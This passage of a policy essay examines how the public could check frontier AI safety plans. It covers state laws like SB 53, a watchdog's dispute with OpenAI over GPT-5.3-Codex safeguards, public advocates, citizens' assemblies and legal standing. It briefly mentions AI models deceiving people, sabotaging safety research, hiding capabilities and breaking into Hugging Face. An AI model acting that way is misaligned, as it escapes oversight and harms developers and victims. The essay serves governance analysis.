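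| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency also receives reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 72 hours |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | Loss of an auditor's official status; AB 1405 also allows referral to the attorney general | None |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

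In all three states the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of revenue, while a 3 percent penalty would be $600 million. California's legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before it passed SB 53. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). She had praised the law as "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety" (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

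Supporters can reply that a lawsuit also damages a company's reputation and worries its customers and investors. These effects probably deter companies more than the fine does, but only if the attorney general sues.

Federal policy could also weaken the state enforcers. Shortly before New York's law, the White House issued an executive order that threatens states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of some broadband funding over their AI laws, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, but a court might find that the statute conflicts with federal law, and Congress could override the statute. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

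The Federal Communications Commission has also asked whether it could override state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, outsiders would lose their right to read the frameworks and the official who can enforce them.

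The White House accord of September 2026 would not make up for that loss. It is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no court can enforce it. Its measures include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An outside auditor would be a useful check, but none of these measures lets the public challenge a framework.

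### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI denied (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

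The group, the Midas Project, pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the group concluded that OpenAI had broken the law.

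OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the model's safety report, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in testing, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

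The company also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that the company should have clarified the rule before the release.

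Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, also rejected OpenAI's explanation. After reading the relevant documents, he wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and may change the plan when necessary.

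The attorney general's office told Nolan it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm, deny or comment on potential or ongoing investigations. Nolan's article mentions no formal complaint, and no state lawsuit over the release is publicly known.

The dispute depended first on the meaning of a published sentence, which a court could probably have settled without seeing any unpublished test results. If the judge agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI's good faith might not have protected it, because SB 53 excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes in what a company says about its safety work but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. If the judge agreed with OpenAI, the court would next have to decide whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the company's unpublished tests would matter. The Midas Project might have obtained a ruling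 on both points under nuclear licensing rules by turning its complaint into a contention, but under SB 53 it could only ask the attorney general to bring a case.

### When the enforcer does not act

An attorney general may have good reasons not to sue, such as weak evidence or a more urgent case. Secrecy can protect an investigation and keep a false accusation from harming a company. But an outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether officials rejected the complaint after careful review or never looked at it.

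Officials may also lack the expertise to judge the tests. Cease, Weaver and colleagues reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". This should help, although his office has to enforce many other laws.

An attorney general may also have dealt with the company before. Bonta's office made a deal that let OpenAI complete its restructuring as a for-profit business. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him in a letter to revisit the deal, arguing that a trial had revealed new evidence about the company's governance (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). The coalition could publicise its letter, but SB 53 gives outsiders no formal way to petition, even to complain about a framework.

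Supporters of public enforcement can point out that the United States has many attorneys general, so one who does nothing can't stop the others from acting. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall opened an investigation under his state's consumer protection law, which his office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, which her office said may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

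These officials acted without a frontier AI law of their own, which supports the view that public enforcers can respond quickly to a serious incident. But they acted after a widely reported attack. The Midas Project complained about safeguards missing before any harm occurred, when a safety plan is most useful, and officials faced much less public pressure to act on its complaint.

American courts seldom force an official to bring a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law, and state attorneys general generally have similar freedom. Congress dealt with this in some environmental laws by letting citizens sue polluters directly. Under the Clean Water Act, a person must usually give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation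 in court. A similar clause in SB 53 would have let the Midas Project ask a judge to interpret OpenAI's framework if Bonta had declined to do so.

AI companies would probably object that such suits would let rivals and campaigners harass them over every unclear sentence. The companies could respond by making their frameworks even vaguer, which would leave fewer promises to enforce. Citizen suits would therefore work better alongside minimum standards that the companies do not write themselves.

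A milder option is the NRC's rule that anyone can ask the agency to take enforcement action against a licensee, without proving standing or filing a contention. If the staff refuse, they must give their reasons in writing, although courts generally won't review the refusal. If California adopted this rule, the attorney general would not have to sue OpenAI, but he would have to explain whether high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project would get an answer, and other companies would learn how the state interprets an ambiguous framework.

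## Public advocates, citizens' assemblies and the case for representing a global public

The Midas Project complained about OpenAI because its job is to hold AI companies to their commitments. Most people have little reason to bring such a challenge. By the NRC's estimates, a petitioner in an average nuclear case spends about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $170,000. Suppose challenging an AI company's safety plan cost the same, and success would spare the world $1 billion in expected damage. Shared among eight billion people, the benefit would be about 12 cents each, so nobody would have a good financial reason to start.

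A reactor's neighbours can also leave the work of challenging a safety plan to others, but there are fewer of them and each has more to lose. Supporters of representation think that when a risk is spread over the whole world, governments should provide someone to speak for those exposed. Governments could appoint a public advocate, an official or funded body that argues the public's side in a regulatory case. They could also convene a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to match the population, and ask it for recommendations after it has heard the evidence.

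### An office that argues the public's side

After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) included Anne Trunk, a resident of nearby Middletown, and issued its report in October.

At the time, the NRC's staff and the company usually settled their disagreements informally before a hearing, and the staff then defended the result. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island proposed an Office of Hearing Counsel that would stay out of those negotiations. Its lawyers would join the formal hearing as "an objective party", make sure vital safety issues were resolved, and appeal if the licensing board ruled against them. The commission also wanted the judges to pursue any safety issue "whether or not it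 is raised by a party". Under that rule, the judges would examine the omission of a school from an evacuation plan even if no parent had noticed it.

In January 1980, the NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, called the licensing process a "sham" as a public forum for resolving every safety issue. It supported a similar office of public counsel and public funding for intervenors. Congress created neither office. Carter set up a committee to oversee nuclear safety, as Kemeny had also recommended, but it was short-lived.

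Kemeny's hearing counsel would have been only partly a public advocate, because an objective party may decide that the company is right, whereas an advocate represents a client from the start. More than 40 US states already have a consumer advocate for electricity and gas customers, who can join a case about utility prices, demand the company's documents, hire expert witnesses and appeal to a court.

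States differ in who chooses the advocate. In California the governor appoints one, subject to the state senate's approval, and in Florida a committee of legislators does. Ohio's attorney general names a board with members from consumer, labour and farming groups, and the board hires the advocate. A levy that utilities pay and pass on to their customers funds most of these offices.

The economist Stephen Littlechild, formerly Britain's electricity regulator, studied Florida from 1976 to 2002 and found that settlements negotiated by the state's public advocate accounted for most of the rate reductions electricity customers won. Success in safety is harder to measure than a lower bill, because people can't see the accidents that didn't happen.

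The offices are also easy to weaken. Ohio's legislature cut its advocate's budget from about $8.5 million to $5.6 million in 2011. New Jersey created a Department of the Public Advocate with a much wider remit in 1974, abolished it in 1994, restored it in 2005 and abolished it again in 2010.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, has a milder version. A 1978 law provided for an Office of Public Participation, but FERC didn't open it until 2021, after Congress told the agency to report on its progress. The office, whose director has a four-year term, helps people take part in cases but does not argue its own. The same law lets FERC pay the costs of people who contribute substantially to a decision and could not otherwise afford to take part, but by 2021 it had never paid anyone.

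### Paying outsiders to bring the challenge

A government can fund the people who already object instead of running an advocate's office. Several groups can then raise different worries, and if an official overlooks a problem, someone else is more likely to be looking for it.

In the 1970s some American agencies considered funding public interest groups that could not afford to take part in their proceedings. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* describes a 1975 law that let the Federal Trade Commission pay for lawyers and expert witnesses for parties who could not afford them and who represented an interest that would otherwise go unheard. Congress set aside $1 million for this, but repealed the power in 1994.

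The NRC asked the Comptroller General, who rules on how federal agencies may spend their money, whether it could do the same. He said it could if it was unable to make a proper licensing decision without a party's help and that party could not afford to take part. He took no position on whether funding was a good idea. The NRC declined to provide it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings*.

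Congress then barred the use of funds from its 1980 energy spending law to pay the expenses of parties intervening in regulatory cases. The Comptroller General decided that the ban covered even the free transcripts that the NRC had begun giving intervenors. Congress repeated the ban each year and in 1992 extended it to all later energy spending laws. FERC's money comes from the same laws, so it is doubtful whether FERC could use its 1978 power to pay people.

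Canada and California took the opposite course.

| Scheme | Who pays | When people learn if they will be paid | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, under a 1988 law that expired in 1996 | The company or public body that proposes the project | Before the hearing | The group lacks money, speaks for an interest the hearing needs to consider, and has a record of concern about it |
| Canada's nuclear regulator, since 2011 | The regulator, which recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses | Before the hearing | The applicant can offer useful, specific information, in the view of a separate review committee |
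| California utility cases | The utility, which passes the cost on to customers | After the decision | The group made a substantial contribution to the decision and would otherwise face serious financial hardship |
| US nuclear licensing | Nobody | Never | Congress forbids payment |

The timing of the payment decision matters a great deal to the resident near Oak Hill School. In Ontario she could have hired a transport planner knowing that the money was there. California's rule discourages weak claims, but she would have to find a planner willing to wait for payment and risk getting none if the judges were not persuaded. Professional groups that appear in many cases can bear that risk, and they do much of the advocacy in California.

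Ontario's scheme was generous enough to alarm the companies that paid for it. When the public utility Ontario Hydro sought approval for a 25-year plan that included new reactors, it had to give its opponents more than C$20 million. It withdrew the plan in 1993, but the funded experts' work was not the only reason, because demand for electricity had by then fallen short of the utility's forecasts.

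Canada's scheme for funding intervenors in nuclear hearings is smaller, and the right it funds is weaker. Intervenors file written submissions and may speak briefly, but they can't cross-examine the company's witnesses, so a group that can afford an engineer's report still can't make the company's engineer respond to it.

Funding solves the practical problem that intervenors complain about most, but it helps only if someone comes forward. It also doesn't settle what a representative of the whole public should ask for. An electricity advocate can assume that customers want lower bills, but the public is divided about AI, and neither an advocate nor a campaign group has special authority to say how much danger people should accept in return for AI's benefits.

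### How a citizens' assembly works

Supporters of citizens' assemblies think that ordinary people, given time and information, should answer that question. In spring 2026 Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly on how the county government should use AI. The organisers describe it as the first American citizens' assembly on AI policy.

According to Barrett and Greene, Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, sent 15,000 recruitment letters to addresses from voter and tax records. It delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations to reach people without a permanent address. The organisers then drew members from those who replied so that the assembly resembled the county's population.

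This second draw is stratified random selection. Suppose 10,000 letters bring 400 replies, 240 from people with degrees and 160 from people without, in a place where only 30 percent of adults have degrees. For an assembly of 100, the organisers draw 30 of the 240 graduates and 70 of the 160 others. Each graduate who replied has a 12.5 percent chance of a seat, and each of the others has about 44 percent. The assembly then matches the population on education, though the organisers still know nothing about the 9,600 people who didn't answer. They can correct only for what they measure, so some assemblies, such as Climate Assembly UK in 2020, also balance people's opinions on the subject.

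Forty people began the Snohomish assembly, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members, among them a retired engineer, a social worker and a police officer in training. Members received $500 each and free childcare. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports about 40 hours of work, so the pay was about $12.50 an hour. That is enough to help some people attend who would never come to a council meeting, but it does not replace a weekend's wages.

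During the first of three weekends, experts in technology, law and government gave talks and took questions, and members went through a list of the county's existing AI tools. On the second, members acted out scenes, including one in which a heart patient struggled with an automated emergency line. They posted draft proposals on the walls for others to mark up with sticky notes.

Under one draft, the county would have to stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time. Some members thought 5 percent was a better limit. For a system that handles 1,000 cases a month, the first limit allows 150 mistakes and the second allows 50. No expert could have settled this for them, because it depends on how much inconvenience or harm residents will accept for a faster service.

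Proposals needed 80 percent of an anonymous vote to pass, and 35 passed. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace a whole department or class of jobs fell short with 79 percent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one too few.

The assembly's members wanted humans to make final decisions, staff to disclose when AI had helped write an email, and the county to set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and employees. The board would sort systems by risk and plan the audits. The members seem to have wanted oversight to continue after their three weekends of meetings because the county would keep buying software.

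### What became of the French and Irish proposals

Most assemblies have no power of their own, so their influence depends on what the sponsor promises. The Snohomish county council voted 3–1 to hold an assembly and consider its recommendations, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but recognition does not make the recommendations binding.

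French president Emmanuel Macron made a much larger promise to a citizens' assembly, saying he would send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. His government had brought together 150 people drawn by lot in October 2019 and asked them how the country could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. The assembly gave him 149 proposals in June 2020.

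He immediately rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and ministers narrowed many others before parliament passed a climate law in August 2021. The government said it had acted on most of the proposals in some form, but the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about a tenth had been adopted in full. When members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

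In 2016, Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair. Its resolution required the government to respond to each recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a referendum, to give a date. The members spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for years. In April 2017, 64 percent voted to recommend allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the results, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66.4 percent to 33.6.

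A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, led to two referendums in March 2024, but voters rejected both by large majorities. The government had written its own, weaker wording for the question about care, so voters did not vote on the assembly's original proposal on care.

The Irish method suits a safety plan better because a regulator can promise to publish an answer to each recommendation by a fixed date, but cannot honestly promise to accept an assembly's recommendations before hearing them. Europe's chemical law requires something similar of an authority that has consulted the public. Unlike the Irish government, however, an AI company does not face voters who can see whether it has answered.

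### Public panels on AI

AI companies have begun to consult panels too, mostly about how their products should behave. In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* project brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which plan and act for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash took part. Participants read briefing papers, talked in small groups online and questioned experts. Outside academics and civil society groups had checked the papers for balance.

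Participants were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about their use in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the exercise, but the lab's announcement does not mention any company committing to adopt the results. Another forum, with more companies, is planned for 2026.

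A month earlier the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* asked 202 Americans and 52 people from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which regulates software that makes decisions about people. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups to tell whether people had changed their minds because of the discussion or because of something in the news. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, which shows that legislators can abandon a text soon after a careful panel has given advice on it.

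OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the company's rules for its models' behaviour. Participants largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with. Their views affected the rules unusually directly, but OpenAI wrote the questions, judged the answers and chose the changes. Because it was a survey, participants also did not have to defend their views to one another.

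Governments and universities have run panels closer to the Irish design. The Swiss technical university EPFL obtained 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office and chose 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals on matters such as privacy and human control (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). About 150 people from all 27 EU countries took part in a three-month panel on democracy that also discussed AI. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations that will "inform" its work (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps*). In Utah, a group of non-profit organisations is testing public forums on AI policy (The Daily Universe, *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making*).

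These projects build on experiments from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains how the researchers turned the results into written principles and trained a model to follow them. OpenAI gave grants for similar trials, and Meta held forums with Stanford. In 2024, while Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency, its government convened 60 randomly chosen residents.

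None of these sponsors asked a panel whether a frontier AI framework was good enough. Participants discussed the familiar subjects of manners, privacy, jobs and public services, and left biological weapons and loss of control to the companies. Other bodies want assemblies with a broader remit. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one in Britain.

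### Who sets the limit and who checks the evidence

An assembly would be a poor judge of a company's test results. Xiyue (2026) explains in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that diagnosing a technical problem needs speed and specialist knowledge, and that the details may be dangerous to share with a large group. Assemblies are better at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Rose (2026), who used to work on governance at Meta, describes a similar division of roles in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, in which the public chooses priorities and experts put them into practice.

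Neither of them addresses who should object when the experts work for the company. A public advocate could do that. This suggests a division of labour in which an assembly would decide how much risk is tolerable and an advocate would challenge a developer's evidence that its model stays within that limit.

The filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons are a suitable test. Stricter filters catch more dangerous requests but block more innocent questions from students and researchers. Suppose people send a model 2,000 dangerous requests and one million legitimate biology questions a month, and engineers can offer two settings.

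| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get through | 1 in 100, or 20 a month | 1 in 1,000, or 2 a month |
| Legitimate questions refused | 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 a month | 1 in 100, or 10,000 a month |

The assembly hears from biosecurity specialists, biology teachers and the company. It learns that most dangerous requests come from people who could never make a weapon, and that one success could kill thousands. It votes for the stricter setting and adds that the limit must apply in every language the model supports. The vote is advisory, so the limit becomes binding only if legislators or a regulator adopt it.

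The company reports that it tried 1,000 dangerous requests and none got through. The advocate's statistician points out that this is weaker evidence than it looks. If the filter let through 1 request in 1,000, the company would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tries (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With 3,000 tries, that chance would fall to 5 percent. The advocate also takes up the biologist's complaint that every request was in English.

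A regulator or a board like the NRC's then rules on both points. If the advocate wins, the company has to run more tests before release or restrict the model in languages it has not tested. The company would no longer write the standard that challengers have to use, and neither side could argue that the limit of 1 in 1,000 is too lax or too strict.

The biologist would no longer need standing, 1,650 hours or an expert of her own, but she would need to convince the advocate. An advocate who turned her down should have to give reasons, and she might still want some right to go to court herself.

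This division of roles between the assembly and the advocate works less well when a hazard's likelihood is hard to measure. Engineers can measure how often a filter fails, but they have no agreed way to measure how likely a misaligned model is to sabotage its developer's work. An assembly could still say how sure it wants the company to be, and the advocate could attack weak reasoning, but any disagreement would be about judgment rather than a number. Someone also has to turn the assembly's wishes into a test. A requirement that covers "every language the model supports" is easy to check, but "as safe as is reasonable" would give most of the power back to whoever interprets it.

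In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving randomly chosen people a more definite power. A council of 100 Americans would train for three months, serve for two years, and select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. A government testing centre would analyse the candidate constitutions and warn the council when models had become too advanced for the chosen ones. The council would choose between finished documents, so nobody would have to interpret vague wishes, and the contracts would give companies a reason to comply. But a constitution covers how a model behaves and does not address whether the company's safeguards against theft or sabotage are adequate. Frazier also provides no advocate to contest the testing centre's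 conclusions.

### Keeping the representatives independent

Critics of appointed representatives worry about capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. Ohio and New Jersey show that politicians can cause capture by cutting a body's budget. An AI advocate would be more vulnerable than most because it would hire from the same small pool of specialists as the AI companies, at lower pay, and its staff might hope to return to those companies.

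Some familiar measures can help protect a public advocate's independence. A levy on developers, set by law, is harder to cut quietly than an annual grant, and a fixed term protects a director who annoys the governor. The power of appointment can also be divided. In California, the governor, the attorney general and the head of the state energy commission each choose one member of a committee that reviews safety at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Funding independent intervenors as well would give the public another voice if the advocate were timid.

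An assembly is harder for companies to influence in advance because nobody knows who will be in it, but they can influence what its members read. Under Frazier's plan, AI experts in government and industry would write the training materials. Stanford's outside reviewers were meant to limit that kind of influence. The lottery can also go wrong. In 2018, organisers of the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through acquaintances, and removed those members.

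The sponsor's control of the agenda is a more common complaint. Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish assembly, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the subject in their own time, and the facilitators eventually attached them as an appendix. Another member saw the list of AI tools already in use and asked why the tools were there at all. The organisers answered that they had to respect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls.

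An assembly that discusses everything will settle little, but a sponsor who picks the question can exclude the hard choices. A company could ask a panel how strict its filters should be and never ask whether to release the model. An independent body could set the original question, and members could have the right to add one of their own by a large majority. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which builds on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, treats the choice of issue as part of designing the assembly, so the sponsor has to defend it before anyone is invited.

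An assembly whose sponsor ignores its advice may do more harm than no assembly, since the French members ended up more disappointed than people who had never been asked. Rose argues that consultation builds trust and cites Taiwan, where by Audrey Tang's account trust rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as the government tried new ways to involve the public. The government also changed many other things in those years and handled the start of the pandemic well, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from consultation. The evidence from Ireland is stronger, and it supports establishing the sponsor's duty to respond before the first meeting.

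### Deciding for people abroad

The most relevant objection for a global public is that these proposals leave out people in other countries. Frazier's 100 Americans would choose values for models that people in Lagos and Jakarta also use, and he hopes that private buyers will adopt the same standard. An American advocate would represent Americans. If the assembly in the filter example accepted two dangerous requests a month, it would accept them for people in other countries too.

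A national body can reduce the problem. A statute could tell the advocate to represent everyone exposed to a model, wherever they live, much as EU law makes an authority consult a neighbouring country about a chemical cloud that might cross the border. An assembly could hear witnesses from abroad. But the advocate and the assembly would still answer to one country's politicians, who have little reason to spend money or delay a profitable product for foreigners.

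A global assembly is the obvious alternative, and Fortune (2023) published an early argument for one. Under that proposal, the global assembly would set general limits and basic rights, and local assemblies would then write policies for their own countries. Organisers tried something similar for climate change in 2021, when 100 people chosen through a lottery of places around the world discussed the crisis online and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

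If 100 seats were allocated by population among about 8.2 billion people, each member would represent 82 million. India would have 18 seats, China 17, the United States four and Britain one at most. The two countries with the most powerful AI companies would hold about a fifth of the seats, and most members would come from places with no frontier developer. These members could reasonably be less willing than Californians to accept a risk when the profits go elsewhere, or more eager for cheap medical advice. Companies and their governments are not currently required to find out what people in these places think.

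Members of a global citizens' assembly would need interpreters, reliable internet connections and the freedom to speak openly, which some governments would deny them. Nobody would have a duty to reply to them either. Ireland's government promised its parliament a response to the country's citizens' assembly, but there is no world parliament to demand one.

Campaigners hope to connect citizens' deliberation to existing institutions. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI*, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies to feed into international talks. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The talks have no power over a company's safety plan, but they would put the recommendations before governments that have some power over it, and those governments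 could agree in advance to publish their replies.

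## Who would have standing to challenge a frontier AI safety plan

A woman in Lagos cannot vote for the American governor who appoints a public advocate or the legislators who convene a citizens' assembly. If she thinks an American company's safety plan endangers her, she might try to challenge it herself, and a court would first ask whether she has standing. A hospital, a campaign group or the biologist who noticed the English-only tests would face the same question.

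Suppose Congress did what supporters of hearings want and required a federal regulator to approve each frontier AI framework before the company could release a model. The regulator then approves a framework under which the company tests its weapons filters only in English and has few safeguards against cyberattacks. Anyone who wants a federal court to overturn the approval needs a personal stake in the result, because the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. Congress can add other conditions, such as having been a party to the regulator's case.

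### Injury, cause and remedy

The constitutional test has three parts. The person suing must have a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is about to happen. The conduct she complains of must cause the injury, and a ruling in her favour must be likely to prevent or repair it.

The Supreme Court's best-known statement of the standing test is in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before funding projects that could harm endangered species, and the government had decided that this duty did not apply abroad. Two members of a conservation group swore that they had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, home to the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant, and hoped to return. The Court held that hoping to return "some day", without a date or plans, did not show an imminent injury.

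The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue over a violation, but the justices still rejected the suit. They held that Congress can't turn the interest everyone has in seeing the law obeyed into a right to sue in federal court. They also said that someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam can sue over a missing environmental study, even if the study might not have changed the decision, while someone at the other end of the country can't.

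Neighbours of a hazardous facility may be able to raise the risk of a disaster in court by showing a much smaller injury. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. They could not show that an accident would ever happen. But the plants' ordinary operation would release a little radiation and warm two lakes the neighbours used, and the companies probably would not have built the plants without the cap. The Supreme Court decided that this was enough for standing, although it upheld the cap.

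*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is more useful to people without a plant nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and rising seas were taking coastal land that Massachusetts owned. Five of the nine justices let the state sue, even though climate change affects everyone. American transport produced only about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, so regulating cars could not stop the sea from rising, but the majority thought it was enough that regulation would slow the damage. By that reasoning, someone challenging one AI company's framework would not have to show that a better one would also protect her from every other company's models.

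Massachusetts had two advantages that few AI objectors would share. It could point to land it was losing, and the majority gave it extra consideration because it was a state. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court was less welcoming to states that complained of indirect costs from federal policy.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, but they argued that they would have to treat patients who suffered complications. The Court found this connection too remote. It reasoned that the doctors' theory would let a doctor challenge almost any relaxed safety rule because someone might get hurt and need treatment.

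The medical associations in the case also claimed standing because they had spent money opposing the FDA's decisions. The Court replied that an organisation can't create standing by spending money on research and advocacy against a policy it dislikes. This is a serious obstacle for AI watchdogs, which mostly do research and advocacy.

A hospital would have a stronger claim to standing than those doctors if its own computers were the target. It would still have to show that an attack was likely enough and that the weak framework would contribute to it.

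### How large a risk has to be

American courts have occasionally accepted a small risk spread over many people as grounds for standing. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a case that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had brought against the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had allowed companies to keep producing some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The evidence suggested that this decision added about 1 in 200,000 to a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. At that rate, about two or three of the group's nearly 500,000 members would become ill. The judges allowed the case to proceed.

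A campaign group could try the same calculation for AI. Suppose its expert estimates that testing a model only in English adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills eight million people, a thousandth of the world's population. Each person's added risk of death would then be 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million a year. Over five years it would be about 1 in 200,000, the same probability as in the ozone case.

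The judges would ask where the first 1 in 1,000 came from. Scientists had measured how the ozone layer thins and how ultraviolet light causes cancer, but nobody has comparable data on how often a gap in a company's tests leads to an epidemic. A criminal would also have to decide to use the model, and federal judges are reluctant to base standing on guesses about what strangers will do. In 2007 the same appeals court tightened its approach to require both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included.

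The injury test makes standing harder to establish for people who worry about rare catastrophes. A hospital that can show a dozen recent attacks on similar hospitals has a much stronger case for standing than a group worried about one event that might kill millions.

### Why Texas could not sue over a nuclear waste site

People who meet the constitutional test for standing may still lose if they took part in the regulator's proceeding in the wrong way. Texas lost for this reason in the Supreme Court case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

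In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied for a licence to store used reactor fuel in Andrews County, West Texas. It planned to store at least 5,000 tons at first and possibly 40,000 eventually. When the NRC published a draft environmental impact statement, a Texas state agency sent comments, and Governor Greg Abbott asked the NRC to refuse the licence. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and operates oil and gas wells in the region, also commented.

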